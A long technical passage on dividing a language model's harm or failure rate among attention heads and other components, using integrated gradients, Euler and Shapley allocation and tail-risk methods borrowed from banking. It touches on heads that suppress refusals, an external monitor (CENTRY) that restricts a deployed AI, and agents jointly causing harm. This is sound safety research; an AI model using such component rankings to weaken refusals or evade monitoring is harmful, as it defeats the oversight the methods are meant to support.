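Integrated gradients can also be characterized by how it treats products of powers. The straight path divides such a product in proportion to the exponents, so for y₁¹⁰⁰·y₂ with zero baselines, y₁ gets 100/101 of the total and y₂ gets 1/101. For y₁·y₂ the exponents are equal, so each input gets 1/2, as in the earlier example. Integrated gradients is the only method that follows this rule and whose scores for a smooth function are the limit of its scores for the function's polynomial approximations.

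Proportionality is probably the most persuasive of these conditions for a neural network. Heads that write to the residual stream in the same direction affect later layers only through their sum, so it would be odd to attribute more to one head than to another for the same contribution to that sum. The argument is weaker for units that do different things, as in the product of x and x². Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that there is a single best method, and note that no cost-sharing rule has every desirable property.

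### Integrating a loss or a failure rate

Most work on integrated gradients explains one output at a time. Hentschel instead divides up a model's average performance. The method follows the straight path for each observation in a test set, integrates the gradient of the loss (the penalty for a wrong prediction), and averages the results. The contribution of feature j is

Cⱼ = −E[(xⱼ − xⱼ⁰) ∫₀¹ ∂loss/∂xⱼ dt],

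where E is the average over observations. The contributions add up exactly to the reduction in average loss compared with the baseline prediction. They belong to input features, such as the size of a house or a person's occupation, and not to internal components.

A feature's effect on a model's predictions can differ greatly from its effect on their accuracy. Hentschel trained a model to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, then ranked its features twice, by their contributions to its accuracy and by SHAP, a popular method for explaining predictions. The rank correlation was 0.86. Hentschel then flipped some of the labels in the test data without changing the model. The correlation fell by about half with 9% of the labels flipped, and to zero with 17%. For the same reason, an attention head's influence on what a model writes is a poor guide to its share of the model's failures.

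A negative contribution means a feature made the fitted model less accurate on average along the path. Hentschel cautions that removing the feature would not necessarily improve the model, because the contributions depend on one another.

Each contribution is an average over observations, so its standard error is the standard deviation across observations divided by the square root of the number of observations. If a head's scores on Angell and colleagues' 313 requests had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the standard error of its average score would be 5/√313, or about 0.3 points. A head with an average score of 0.2 points could then easily have a true score of zero.

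Hentschel's method needs a differentiable loss, but the policy-gradient identity makes it possible to integrate a failure rate over internal components as well. Let λᵢ be the multiplier on head i's difference from its baseline, and raise the multipliers of all the heads in a layer together from 0 to 1. The score of head i is

Sᵢ = ∫₀¹ E[h · ∂ log π/∂λᵢ] dλ,

where h is 1 for a failing answer and 0 for an acceptable one, and both the average and the answer's probability π are those of the model with every multiplier at λ. The scores add up to the failure rate with the heads working normally minus the failure rate with all of them at their baselines.

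The model writes different answers at each setting, so the developer has to sample new answers every time. With 20 settings and 500 answers to each of the 313 requests, that means about 3.1 million answers. The developer can still check the sum, because the failure rate at both ends can be measured by counting. But a mismatch can now come from too few settings or from random variation in the answers. If the gap is much larger than the standard errors of the sum and the two measured rates, the integral needs more settings. Sampling more answers at the existing settings won't close the gap.

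## Dividing the total with Euler and Shapley allocation

Euler allocation needs one gradient, but its shares add up to the total only when multiplying every part by the same factor multiplies the total by that factor too. The Shapley value, from game theory, can divide any total but takes far more compute.

### Euler's identity

Let u₁, …, uₙ be the sizes of the parts and R(u) the total. R is homogeneous of degree one if

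R(λu) = λR(u) for every λ > 0,

so that doubling every part doubles the total. Differentiate both sides with respect to λ. By the chain rule, the left side becomes Σ uᵢ ∂R/∂uᵢ, with the gradient taken at λu. The right side becomes R(u). Setting λ to 1 gives Euler's identity:

Σ uᵢ ∂R/∂uᵢ = R(u).

Each part's Euler share is its size times the gradient of the total with respect to that size. For example, if two independent quantities have standard deviations of 3 and 4, their sum has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. The Euler shares are 3 × 3/5 = 1.8 and 4 × 4/5 = 3.2, which add up to 5.

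If doubling every part multiplies the total by 2ᵏ, the total has degree k, and the same steps show that the terms add up to k times the total. The earlier example of two heads causing (a + b)² failures has degree two, so their first-order scores of 24 and 8 added up to twice the 16 failures. Halving them gives 12 and 4, the path-integrated scores. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) uses this relationship to replace integrated gradients with a single gradient in homogeneous networks. A network is homogeneous if it has no constant terms and uses the ReLU activation function, which keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero. Language models aren't homogeneous, because softmax and normalisation don't scale this way.

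Tasche also points out the converse, that a smooth total equals the sum of its Euler terms at every point only if it is homogeneous of degree one.

### Why banks use the gradient

Many rules, including an equal split, produce shares that add up to the total. Tasche argues for Euler allocation on the grounds that it leads to good decisions about what to buy. Suppose a portfolio has an expected return of 10 and a risk of 100, so its ratio of return to risk is 10%. If one asset's expected return divided by its risk contribution is higher than 10%, buying slightly more of it should raise the portfolio's ratio. Tasche proves that, for a smooth risk measure, only the gradient guarantees this for all expected returns.

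To see why, let M be the portfolio's return, R its risk and m the asset's return, and let R′ be the rate at which the risk rises as the bank increases its holding of the asset. If the bank increases the holding by a small fraction h, the ratio becomes about

(M + hm)/(R + hR′).

When R′ is positive, the new ratio is higher than M/R exactly when m/R′ is higher than M/R. The asset's risk contribution must therefore be R′. If m is 3 and R′ is 20, the asset's ratio is 15%, and holding 1% more of it raises the portfolio's ratio to 10.03/100.2, or 10.01%. If a rule set the contribution at 40 instead, the asset's ratio would be 7.5%, and the bank would wrongly sell some of it.

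A developer who measures a model's usefulness as well as its risk could use the same argument to decide whether to turn components slightly up or down, but not whether to switch off a whole head.

Even in finance, not everyone accepts the method. Tasche cites one critic who considers it incompatible with the decentralised way large banks manage risk, and others who think insurers don't need to allocate capital at all. Tasche also acknowledges that the reasoning relies heavily on the portfolio's profit being a linear function of the assets' profits. Buying more of one bond doesn't normally change what another pays, but turning up an attention head changes the inputs to every later layer.

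### Shares of the worst cases

The contributions do add up at the end of the network. The residual stream is a sum, and the score of each possible next token is a weighted sum of the normalised stream. Suppose the harm score Z is the gap between the scores of two tokens, one that begins a harmful answer and one that begins a refusal. Then for each input,

Z = Z₁ + … + Zₙ,

where Zᵢ is what component i contributes directly. Any constant term counts as one more component.

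This requires treating the normalisation factor as a constant. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) shows that otherwise the gradient-times-activation scores before normalisation add up to only ε/(ε + Var) of their sum afterwards, where Var is the variance of the activations and ε is the small number that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.00001, that is 0.001%. With the factor fixed, the shares describe how the components produced the recorded score, but they don't predict the effect of scaling a component, because that would change the factor too. They also leave out a head's effects through later layers.

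Now imagine a multiplier on each contribution, normally equal to 1. The average harm score has degree one in these multipliers, and each component's Euler share is its average contribution. The tail mean also has degree one: if every score doubles, the worst 1% of inputs are still the same inputs, and their average score doubles. According to Tasche's formula, a component's share of the tail mean is its average contribution in the worst cases:

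share of i = E[Zᵢ | Z is in the worst fraction].

A small change in a multiplier can move some inputs out of the worst fraction and others into it, but these inputs have almost the same score, so swapping them barely affects the average. To first order, the average changes only because the scores of the inputs already in the worst fraction change.

In the following example, two components contribute to the harm scores of ten equally likely inputs.

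| Inputs | A | B | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| One input | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Eight inputs | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Over all ten inputs, A contributes 0.5 on average and B contributes 2, so B supplies 80% of the mean harm score of 2.5. But in the worst fifth, A contributes 2.5 on average and B contributes 2, so A supplies more than half of the tail mean of 4.5. Increasing A's contributions by 1% raises the two worst scores to 5.04 and 4.01. The tail mean rises by 0.025, which is 1% of A's contribution of 2.5, as expected.

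A developer who looked only at average harm would start with B, which adds a similar amount to almost every answer. Starting with A is better if the aim is to make the worst answers less harmful.

Averaging the percentages gives a slightly different result. A supplies 80% of the worst score and 25% of the next, an average of 52.5%, while its Euler share is 2.5/4.5, or 55.6%. The Euler share is higher because it gives more weight to the more harmful case. *A tale of two allocations* (2026) proves that the two calculations agree throughout the tail only if a part's expected share is the same at every level of severity in the tail.

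Shares can also be negative. *Capital allocation under the Fundamental Review of Trading Book* (2018) notes that this can happen to holdings that hedge others. In a language model, a head that supports refusals would have a negative share if it lowered the harm score in the worst cases. Scaringi and Bianchetti (2025), in *Sharpening Shapley Allocation*, consider negative shares valid but awkward for banks and develop ways to remove them without changing the total. For a network, keeping negative shares is probably better, because they identify components that the developer should not switch off.

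These contributions are hard to estimate in practice because they depend on few cases. The worst 1% of Angell and colleagues' 313 requests is only three. Tasche cites a 2002 study by Yamai and Yoshiba that found such estimates to be very volatile, and suggests importance sampling as a remedy.

### Why a failure probability does not qualify

Suppose an answer fails when its harm score Z is at least c. If Z follows a standard normal distribution and c is 3, the failure probability is 0.00135. If every contribution to Z doubles, an answer fails when its original score was at least 1.5, which has probability 0.067. The failure probability rises by a factor of about 50 rather than 2, so it is not homogeneous of degree one.

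To find what the Euler terms add up to, multiply all the contributions by λ. The failure probability becomes

P(λZ ≥ c) = 1 − F(c/λ),

where F(z) is the probability that Z is at most z. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to λ at λ = 1 equals the sum of the Euler terms. That derivative is c·f(c), where f is the density of Z. The standard normal density at 3 is 0.00443, so the terms add up to 0.0133, almost ten times the probability they are meant to divide.

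The mismatch is worse if c is zero, as it is for the gap between token scores in Wu and Hilton's experiments. Multiplying the gap by a positive number never changes its sign, so the Euler terms add up to zero no matter how often the model fails.

When c isn't zero, one can force the terms to add up by rescaling them. The term for component i is f(c)·E[Zᵢ | Z = c], which is proportional to its average contribution on borderline cases. After rescaling, its share is

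P(Z ≥ c) · E[Zᵢ | Z = c]/c.

These shares add up to the right total, but they reflect only answers that barely fail. If the threshold in the ten-input example were 4, the borderline case would have A = 1 and B = 3, so A would get only a quarter of the failure probability, even though it supplies most of the worst score.

Some risk measures qualify for Euler allocation once one takes a root. Variance, for example, has degree two, but its square root, the standard deviation, has degree one. *Capital allocation and tail central moments* (2026) similarly takes the k-th root of measures based on the k-th power of deviations in the tail. No root works for the failure probability in the example, because it doesn't grow as a power of λ.

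Euler allocation can divide the score that marks the start of a fixed worst fraction of answers. Here the worst 0.135% of answers score at least 3, and this threshold doubles if every contribution doubles. The threshold is called value-at-risk, and each part's Euler share of it is the part's average contribution on cases exactly at that score. Euler allocation can also divide a tail mean, but dividing the failure rate itself requires another rule.

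### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed such a rule in 1953 for sharing the gains of cooperation among players. To apply it to a network, start with every component at its baseline and switch the components on one at a time. Record how much the risk changes when each one joins, then average these changes over all possible orders. If v(S) is the risk when the components in S work normally and the others stay at their baselines, the Shapley value of component i is

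φᵢ = E[v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where S contains the components that come before i in a random order.

The Shapley formula uses no gradients, so it works even for a hard failure count. In an earlier example, two heads each added 0.25 to an answer that became a failure at 0.75. Adding the first head leaves the answer below the threshold, and adding the second makes it a failure. Each head comes second in half of the orders, so each gets half of the failure.

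The Shapley values add up to the risk of the full network minus the risk with every component at its baseline, because the changes in risk add up to this difference in every order. Ghorbani and Zou list three more conditions, which resemble those for integrated gradients: components that never change the total get zero, components with the same effect in every combination get equal shares, and when two totals are added, each component's shares are added too. The Shapley value is the only rule that meets these three conditions and whose shares also add up to the difference in risk.

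Shapley allocation can also divide a total among components in different layers. In the earlier two-layer chain, each component had a first-order score of 0.6, so the scores added up to twice the actual total of 0.6. Neither component has any effect unless the other is switched on, so each gets a Shapley value of 0.3. Gradient scores avoid this double counting only when they are summed over a complete cut through the network.

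Exact Shapley allocation is practical only for a few components because the number of combinations grows so quickly. A layer with 32 heads has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, combinations, and for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B the number has 309 digits. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) divides one attention head's importance among its query, key and value, which takes eight combinations.

For larger groups, one can sample random orders and average the changes. The estimates are unbiased, and they add up exactly to the total even with a single order. With 100 orders, scoring 32 heads takes about 3,200 runs per request, or about a million runs for 313 requests. Scaringi and Bianchetti found that the computation needed for sampling rises only linearly with the number of parts. They recommend Shapley allocation for banks with tens of business units, but a language model has far more parts. *A Game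 Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) used an approximation based on pairs of heads to estimate the values of all 704 heads in TinyLlama, a small language model, on 500 mathematics problems. The most important heads were mostly in layers 8 to 16. Such an approximation can miss effects that require three or more heads.

Sampling the model's answers adds another source of error. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) point out in *llmSHAP* that the Shapley value's guarantees assume a deterministic model. If a developer estimates v from sampled answers, two interchangeable heads can get different scores just because the samples differed.

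A more basic problem for harm is that most combinations leave about half the network switched off, and a language model may then write only harmless nonsense. Heads needed for fluent writing would then get a large share of the risk, because harmful answers also require fluency. The developer could reduce this effect by dividing the risk among a small group of suspected heads and leaving the rest of the network on.

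### Neuron Shapley

In 2020, Ghorbani and Zou made this calculation practical for networks with thousands of components. They switched filters off in random orders, stopped each pass once the network's performance was close to zero, and treated the filters still on as having no effect in that order. They also stopped sampling a filter once it was clear whether it belonged in the top 100. Each shortcut made the calculation roughly ten times faster.

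They compared their method with conductance. Removing the 30 filters ranked highest by their method reduced Inception-v3's accuracy to the level of random guessing, while ranking by conductance required removing about twice as many. Their method could also find filters that mattered for one type of image. Removing ten filters selected with it for carousels cut accuracy on carousels to 20%, compared with 64% for ten selected using conductance.

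Because v can be any measure of performance, Ghorbani and Zou could also look for filters responsible for particular failures. They trained a network with 2,976 filters to classify celebrities' faces by gender, then scored each filter by its effect on accuracy for a set of photographs balanced by race and gender. Removing the filters with the most negative scores raised accuracy on Black women's faces from 54.7% to 81.9%, and average accuracy from 84.9% to 91.7%. Choosing filters by conductance instead raised average accuracy to only 88.7% and required removing 105 filters, many more than with Neuron Shapley.

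Another experiment concerned adversarial attacks, which alter an image imperceptibly to make a classifier give a wrong answer. The measure was the attack's success rate minus the accuracy on unaltered images. Removing 16 filters from Inception-v3 lowered the success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 74% to 67%. Choosing filters by conductance required removing 20 for the same protection, and accuracy fell to 53%. The repair protects against the original attack, but Ghorbani and Zou acknowledge that an attacker who knows which filters are missing can design a new one. The success rate of attacks designed on other networks fell by an average of 37%.

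These experiments are good evidence that the method finds important groups of filters. They don't test whether a filter with twice another's score accounts for twice as much of the failure. The failures were also common enough to measure on modest samples of images. With a failure rate of 1.6%, each estimate of v would need many more answers.

### Attributing tail risk to a network's inputs

Chen (2025), in *Explaining Risks*, uses the Shapley value to divide a risk measure, such as a tail mean, among a model's input features. For each group of features, Chen lets those features vary as they do in the data, holds the others constant, and recalculates the risk of the output. Chen notes that Euler's decomposition requires a function of degree one, so it can't be applied directly to complex non-linear models.

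In one example, the price of a stock option had a standard deviation of 19.6 across the market conditions of 2008. The method attributed 13.8 of that to the stock price, 5.7 to volatility and 0.1 to interest rates.

Chen also trained small neural networks to predict the daily returns of Tesla and Google from the returns of 12 industries, and divided up the average loss on each company's worst 5% of days in 2023. Chen counted the part of the return that the network couldn't predict as an additional feature, much as Marks and colleagues count an autoencoder's error as a component. For Google, this unexplained part was the largest contributor.

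Chen shows that a common condition for attributing predictions can't hold for risk. The condition requires the shares for the sum of two models to equal the sum of the shares for each model. In the example with independent standard deviations of 3 and 4, the separate risks add up to 7, but the risk of the sum is 5. The Shapley shares are 2 and 3, and the Euler shares are 1.8 and 3.2. Chen notes that both rules satisfy the remaining conditions, so those conditions can't be used to choose between them.

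The same method could divide a tail mean among internal components. The developer would measure the tail mean for each combination of components, with all the others set to their baselines. In the ten-input example, the tail mean is 2.5 for A alone, 2.5 for B alone, and 4.5 for both together. Whichever component is added first contributes 2.5 and the other contributes 2, so averaging over the two orders gives each 2.25. The worst cases can change from one combination to another, so the developer has to find them again for each combination.

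### Proposals for AI risk budgets

Some people want to use Euler allocation to set risk limits on parts of an AI system that are much larger than neurons or heads. The Delegation Risk framework, an online guide, gives an example on its page *Euler Allocation*. An AI research organisation accepts $10 million of risk a year and gives $4 million of that to its engineering division, which assigns $2 million to code generation. That $2 million is split among a coordinator ($500,000), a code generator ($800,000), a verifier ($400,000) and a human approval step ($300,000).

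According to the page, the main obstacle is the lack of a suitable homogeneous risk measure for AI. Existing classifications, such as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, sort systems into tiers and so have no useful gradient. *RiskTrace* (2026) reviews allocation rules from finance for some risk measures that aren't smooth, but these rules still require a numerical measure of risk. The page suggests using the probability of system-level harm, but the normal example showed that this would not generally work. Expected losses in dollars would fit the page's budget better.

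The framework's page *Compositional Risk Measures* suggests the tail mean of harm instead. It warns that this measure assumes that combining systems creates no extra risk, which may be false for AI. The tail mean of a sum never exceeds the sum of the separate tail means, so any extra risk must come from harm that systems cause only together. For example, one agent might write malicious code that is harmless until another agent deploys it. The agents' separate harms then don't add up to the joint harm, so Euler allocation has no sum of losses to divide.

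*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes a system that monitors a deployed AI from the outside. The system uses the AI's behaviour to infer separate risk ratings for its data, hardware and model, and compares each rating with a budget. If a rating is too high, the monitor can restrict a dataset, reduce the available compute or switch to a safer model. Banerjee and Raju treat the total risk as approximately the sum of the three parts, which they describe as a practical division, not a claim that the causes are independent.

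One of CENTRY's theorems gives exact Euler shares if the total risk is a smooth function of the three ratings and is homogeneous of degree one. The paper describes this as a modelling assumption, not a universal property of AI risk. The assumption is demanding because it depends on the scale of the ratings. For example, a risk equal to 0.02 times a rating has degree one. If we replace the rating with its square root, the same risk becomes 0.02 times the square of the new rating, and the Euler term is twice the risk. CENTRY's ratings run from 0 to 1 and need calibration for each application, so nothing ensures that they have the right scale.

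The assumption also rules out some plausible interactions. If poisoned data is dangerous only when the model is capable enough to act on it, the risk might be proportional to the product of the two ratings, which has degree two. Finally, the monitor must be able to distinguish the sources. Banerjee and Raju prove that it can in a simplified model where each source affects behaviour in a distinguishable way, but warn that real effects may be confounded. If a flawed dataset and a flawed model lead to the same answers, the monitor can't determine from those answers how to divide the risk between them.

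## How the rules behave when risk is non-linear

When flawed data and a capable model cause harm only together, their joint risk isn't the sum of their separate risks. Two components are enough to show how the scoring rules treat such risks. Suppose each component has a multiplier g, which is 0 when the component is at its baseline and 1 when it works normally. The table gives both components' scores for four invented risk functions.

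| Risk R | First-order | Path-integrated | Shapley | Removal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either suffices: 1 − (1 − 0.1g₁)(1 − 0.2g₂) | 0.08, 0.18 | 0.09, 0.19 | 0.09, 0.19 | 0.08, 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Both needed: 0.08·g₁·g₂ | 0.08, 0.08 | 0.04, 0.04 | 0.04, 0.04 | 0.08, 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Saturation: 1 − e^(−(g₁ + 3g₂)) | 0.018, 0.055 | 0.245, 0.736 | 0.332, 0.650 | 0.031, 0.350 | 0.982 |
| Hard threshold: 1 if g₁ + g₂ ≥ 1.5, otherwise 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 | 1 |

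### Overlapping causes and joint causes

In the either-suffices case, a request can fail for two independent reasons. The first component makes it fail with probability 10% and the second with probability 20%. Multiplying out the formula gives

R = 0.1g₁ + 0.2g₂ − 0.02g₁g₂.

The last term corrects for the 2% of requests on which both causes are present, because a request can't fail twice. If a developer removes the first component, those 2% still fail because of the second, so the risk falls by only 8 percentage points. Neither removal effect includes the overlap, so they sum to only 0.26. The path and Shapley scores give each component half of the overlap, which brings the sum to 0.28.

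In the both-needed case, one component might supply dangerous information while the other suppresses a refusal. Removing either one prevents every failure, so each removal effect is 8 points, and adding them counts the same 8 points twice. Path integration and the Shapley value each assign 4 points, or 0.04, to each component. A developer who mistook that score for the effect of removing a component would expect half the failures to remain, but none would.

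First-order scores equal removal effects in both cases because R is linear in each multiplier. Path and Shapley scores agree because both methods divide products equally. The straight path splits g₁g₂ in half, as it did the earlier product of two activations. The Shapley value also splits it in half, because each component is added second in half of the orders. For a product of k multipliers, both methods give each component 1/k of the product, so they agree on any risk that is a sum of such products.

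### Saturation and the choice of scale

For the saturation case, suppose the two components cause an average of one and three independent failures a day, and R is the chance of at least one failure on a given day. With both components active, R is already 98.2%, and a higher failure rate would hardly raise it. The gradient is therefore close to zero, and the first-order scores add up to only 0.073.

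Path integration includes the early part of the path, where the curve is steep. Since the risk depends only on g₁ + 3g₂, the path scores have a ratio of exactly one to three. The Shapley scores are closer together, at about one to two, because whichever component joins first gets most of the credit. The first component raises the risk by 0.632 if it joins first but by only 0.031 if it joins second. The removal effects have a ratio of one to eleven, because removing the first component still leaves three expected failures a day, while removing the second leaves one.

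A developer who plans to switch off the second component needs its removal effect. Switching it off would lower the risk from 0.982 to 0.632, but subtracting its path score of 0.736 would wrongly predict a fall to 0.246.

Here the developer can also avoid the disagreement by measuring the expected number of failures a day instead. That number is g₁ + 3g₂, a plain sum, so all four rules give scores of 1 and 3. In the either-suffices case, changing the risk scale to −log(1 − R) makes the removal effects 0.1054 and 0.2231, which add up to the total of 0.3285. Some of the disagreement between the rules therefore comes from how the developer expresses the risk, not from the network. A change of scale doesn't help in the both-needed case, because it can't give either component an effect of its own.

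The rules also disagree on real models. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods for scoring inputs on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### Smoothing a threshold

The hard-threshold case is like the earlier example in which two heads push an answer over the judge's threshold only when they act together. Each component again has a removal effect of 1 and a Shapley value of 0.5. Path integration attributes none of the risk to either component because the gradient is zero on both sides of the jump.

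One can restore the path score by smoothing the jump with the same S-shaped curve as for the judge's scores:

R = 1 / (1 + e^(−(g₁ + g₂ − 1.5)/s)).

With s = 0.1, the path scores are 0.497 each, while the first-order scores are 0.07 each because the path ends well past the steep part. As s shrinks, the path scores approach 0.5 and the first-order scores approach 0.

A steep curve requires many steps. With s = 0.01, nearly all of the rise happens within about 3% of the path. Taking ten steps and measuring the gradient at the end of each one misses the rise and gives scores of 0.001. Measuring at the middle of each step happens to put one measurement exactly on the threshold, at g = 0.75, and gives scores of 2.5, which is five times too large.

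Smoothing makes the path scores add up, but they may not match the Shapley values. If an answer fails when g₁ + 3g₂ reaches 2, the second component causes the failure on its own, and the first makes no difference, whether the second is on or off. The Shapley values are therefore 0 and 1. The path scores are 0.25 and 0.75 for any steep curve, because both components are half on when the straight path reaches the threshold, and the first contributes a quarter of the sum.

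A developer who averages over prompts still needs smoothing. The average failure rate may change almost smoothly as the multipliers rise, because different prompts cross the threshold at different points. But the gradient for each prompt is zero, so averaging those gradients also gives zero. The policy-gradient identity avoids this problem without an artificial curve.

### Eleven rules from finance

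*RiskTrace* examines eleven formulas that banks, clearing houses and insurers use to set capital or margin, and proves for each whether the allocations from three methods add up to the total. Euler allocation works without restriction for three formulas and only for certain portfolios for one, and fails for seven. Path integration works without restriction for six and with restrictions for four, and fails for one. The Shapley value works without restriction for eight and with restrictions for three.

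The paper explains the failures with portfolios of two trades, each of size 1. If the required capital is the larger of the two positions, max(w₁, w₂), its slope changes abruptly where they are equal. The trades have no unique sensitivities at this kink, because any split of the capital into two non-negative shares is compatible with the slopes on either side. The shares still add up to the total of 1 in every such split. Removing either trade alone leaves the required capital at 1.

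A fixed offset is an amount that doesn't grow with the positions. Suppose the capital is the larger of 2 + w₁ + w₂ and 1 + 3w₁ + 2w₂. It is 6 for the full portfolio and 2 for an empty one. The Euler shares are 3 and 2, which add up to 5 because they omit the constant 1 in the second expression. For the first third of the path from the empty portfolio to the full one, the first expression is larger and both slopes are 1, so the path scores are 7/3 and 5/3. The Shapley values are 5/2 and 3/2. The path scores and the Shapley values each add up to 4, the increase over the empty portfolio.

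Euler allocation also fails if a surcharge makes the requirement grow faster than the position. In an example based on the derivatives industry's standard margin formula, the Euler shares add up to 25, although the requirement is 17.

The worst problems occur when the capital formula switches from one expression to another. Suppose two trades have sizes w₁ and w₂, and the capital is w₁ + w₂ when w₁ is smaller than w₂ and 2w₁ + w₂ otherwise. If both sizes are 1, the capital is 3, but reducing the first trade slightly lowers it to about 2. The two trades stay equal along the whole straight path from zero, so every point on the path after zero lies on the jump, and there is no gradient to integrate. The Shapley value depends only on the capital for the four possible portfolios, and it assigns 2 to the first trade and 1 to the second. It can still fail if the formula is undefined for some smaller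 portfolio, as in one example where dropping one of four positions leaves a negative number under a square root.

### What carries over to networks

*RiskTrace* covers only finance, but a neural network's risk can have similar kinks and offsets. Defining risk as the failure rate in the worst category of request creates a kink where two categories tie for worst. At that point, a component that matters for only one of them has no unique sensitivity. Risk has an offset when part of it doesn't depend on the components that the developer scores. Path integration and the Shapley value then divide only the rest.

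Mixture-of-experts models contain switches because they send each token to only a few of their feed-forward blocks. A path from the baseline usually crosses such a switch at a single point, so the gradient exists almost everywhere but doesn't capture the jump in risk at the crossing. The sum of the scores then differs from the true change in risk by the size of the jump. Adding steps helps diagnose this, because it shrinks a gap caused by coarse steps but not one caused by a jump. The Shapley value has an advantage here because it uses only the network's outputs, and a network produces some output for every combination of components, even if that output is nonsense.

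*RiskTrace* also warns against smoothing the switches in capital rules, because the gradient would be that of a different rule from the one the bank must follow. This objection is weaker for AI developers, who choose their own definition of failure. They should still report the smoothed total next to the real failure rate, so that others can see how much they differ.

Another of the paper's examples shows a mistake that can occur in any calculation done in stages. Two quantities, x₁ and x₂, rise from 0 to 1. The first stage squares x₁ and leaves x₂ alone, and the second stage squares both results, adds them and takes the square root. Integrating the first stage separately and multiplying its scores by the second stage's slopes at the end point gives each quantity a score of 0.707. Integrating the whole calculation at once gives 0.533 for x₁ and 0.881 for x₂. Both pairs add up to 1.414, so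 the sum check doesn't catch the mistake. A developer would make the same mistake by integrating a harm score along a path and then multiplying by the final slope of the curve that converts harm into risk.

### A correct sum with the wrong shares

*RiskTrace* proves that an allocation can pass every check that its parts sum correctly and still misstate the sensitivities. One capital rule multiplies a surplus by a ratio that depends on the trades. An allocation that treats this ratio as constant still adds up, because the omitted effects cancel. In the paper's example, this error shifts an eighth of the surplus from one trade to the other. RelP can have a similar effect in a language model, because it holds the attention weights constant.

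Even a calculation without errors can give scores that say little about what would happen if a component changed slightly. Take a single component with multiplier g, and two possible risk functions:

R = 0.1g and R = 0.3g − 0.2g².

Both risks rise from 0 at the baseline to 0.1 in the actual state, so any complete method gives the component a score of 0.1. Turning the component up by 10% raises the first risk to 0.11 but lowers the second to 0.088. The gradients at the actual state, 0.1 and −0.1, show this difference.

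### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turned this problem into a general theorem about input features. They consider a user who wants to know how a model behaves near an actual input, for example whether raising a feature would raise the output, and who relies only on attribution scores to decide. Their conditions are:

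- The method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function.
- The feature can vary continuously around its actual value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the range that the user is asking about.
- The user can't rule out models that show either behaviour near the actual input and consist of straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size can represent such functions.

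Let the specificity be the user's chance of a correct answer for the least favourable model with one behaviour, and the sensitivity the same chance for the other behaviour. The theorem is that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

A coin toss achieves 0.5 + 0.5 without any information about the model, so the scores are not guaranteed to be better than guessing. Integrated gradients and SHAP, which is based on the Shapley value, are both complete and linear.

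When a model depends on only one feature, completeness requires that feature's score to equal the output minus the average output at the baseline. Changing the model away from the actual input can give the score any value, even if the model stays the same near that input. Two models with opposite behaviour near the input can therefore give the feature the same score.

The theorem is about how little its two conditions on the method guarantee. Sarpong and Commey describe it as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable conditions at once, but integrated gradients satisfies both conditions. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) does prove a conflict between desirable properties, but for rankings of correlated features, which can't be faithful, stable and complete at once.

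A guarantee has to hold for every possible model, so a score that lacks one may still be reliable on ordinary models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this first on the simple family of functions axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn from a normal distribution. For suitable baselines, the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time.

The researchers then trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tabular data and three of images. They tested how well attribution methods predicted whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing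 on the images. The case against complete scores is therefore stronger than the case for gradients, which the researchers could show to be reliable only when the change in a feature is small enough.

### How far the theorem extends to components

Arora and colleagues restate the theorem's setting for components in their Matryoshka paper. The features become the components' multipliers, the actual input becomes the state with every multiplier at 1, and the baseline becomes the state with every multiplier at 0. Path-integrated and Shapley scores are complete and linear in these multipliers.

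Most of the other conditions also seem reasonable for small changes. A developer can turn a head slightly up or down, and the baseline at 0 is well outside that range. The condition on the range of possible models is less certain. Bilodeau and colleagues' construction needs functions that depend on one feature near its actual value, whatever the other features are. The part of a language model after a given layer can represent a great variety of functions, but normalisation and attention mix the components, so we would need a separate proof that the construction is still possible. The two risk functions with a score of 0.1 are enough to show that the problem can arise for components.

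The theorem doesn't cover switching a component off, because the range of interest then reaches the baseline, which violates the second condition. In fact, if the components don't interact, a complete and linear score equals the removal effect exactly, even when R is curved.

Interactions prevent this from helping much. In each of these functions the total risk is 0.08 and both components have path and Shapley scores of 0.04:

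- R = 0.04g₁ + 0.04g₂, where removing one component lowers the risk by 0.04.
- R = 0.08g₁g₂, where removing one component lowers it by 0.08.
- R = 0.08(g₁ + g₂ − g₁g₂), where removing one component doesn't lower it at all.

A developer who saw only the scores could not tell whether switching off one component would prevent all of the failures, half of them, or none.

Developers have the network as well as the scores, and Bilodeau and colleagues recommend evaluating it repeatedly at different values of the feature. If changing a feature by one unit can change the output by at most one unit, five random trials are enough to detect, with over 90% probability, a model whose output can move by more than 1% when the feature changes by 5%. Testing ten features at once with the same reliability takes about 20,000 trials. The method therefore suits a developer testing one head's multiplier, but its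 guarantee requires a known limit on how fast the output can change, and nobody has a useful limit for a large language model.

An easier precaution is to report the gradient at the actual state alongside the path-integrated score. The gradient measures how small changes to that state would affect the risk, which the integrated score doesn't. It needs no extra computation when path integration includes the actual state as its last step.

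### Optimising for the task

Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that users should define the task precisely and look for "a method that directly optimizes the task". Arora and colleagues reply that their Matryoshka method does this. At each training step, the method picks a random number k and keeps roughly the k highest-scoring components close to their normal activity. It moves the others towards their activity on a paired prompt, measures how well the model's original behaviour survives, and adjusts the scores by gradient descent. This produces a ranking whose top k components preserve the behaviour as well as possible for every k.

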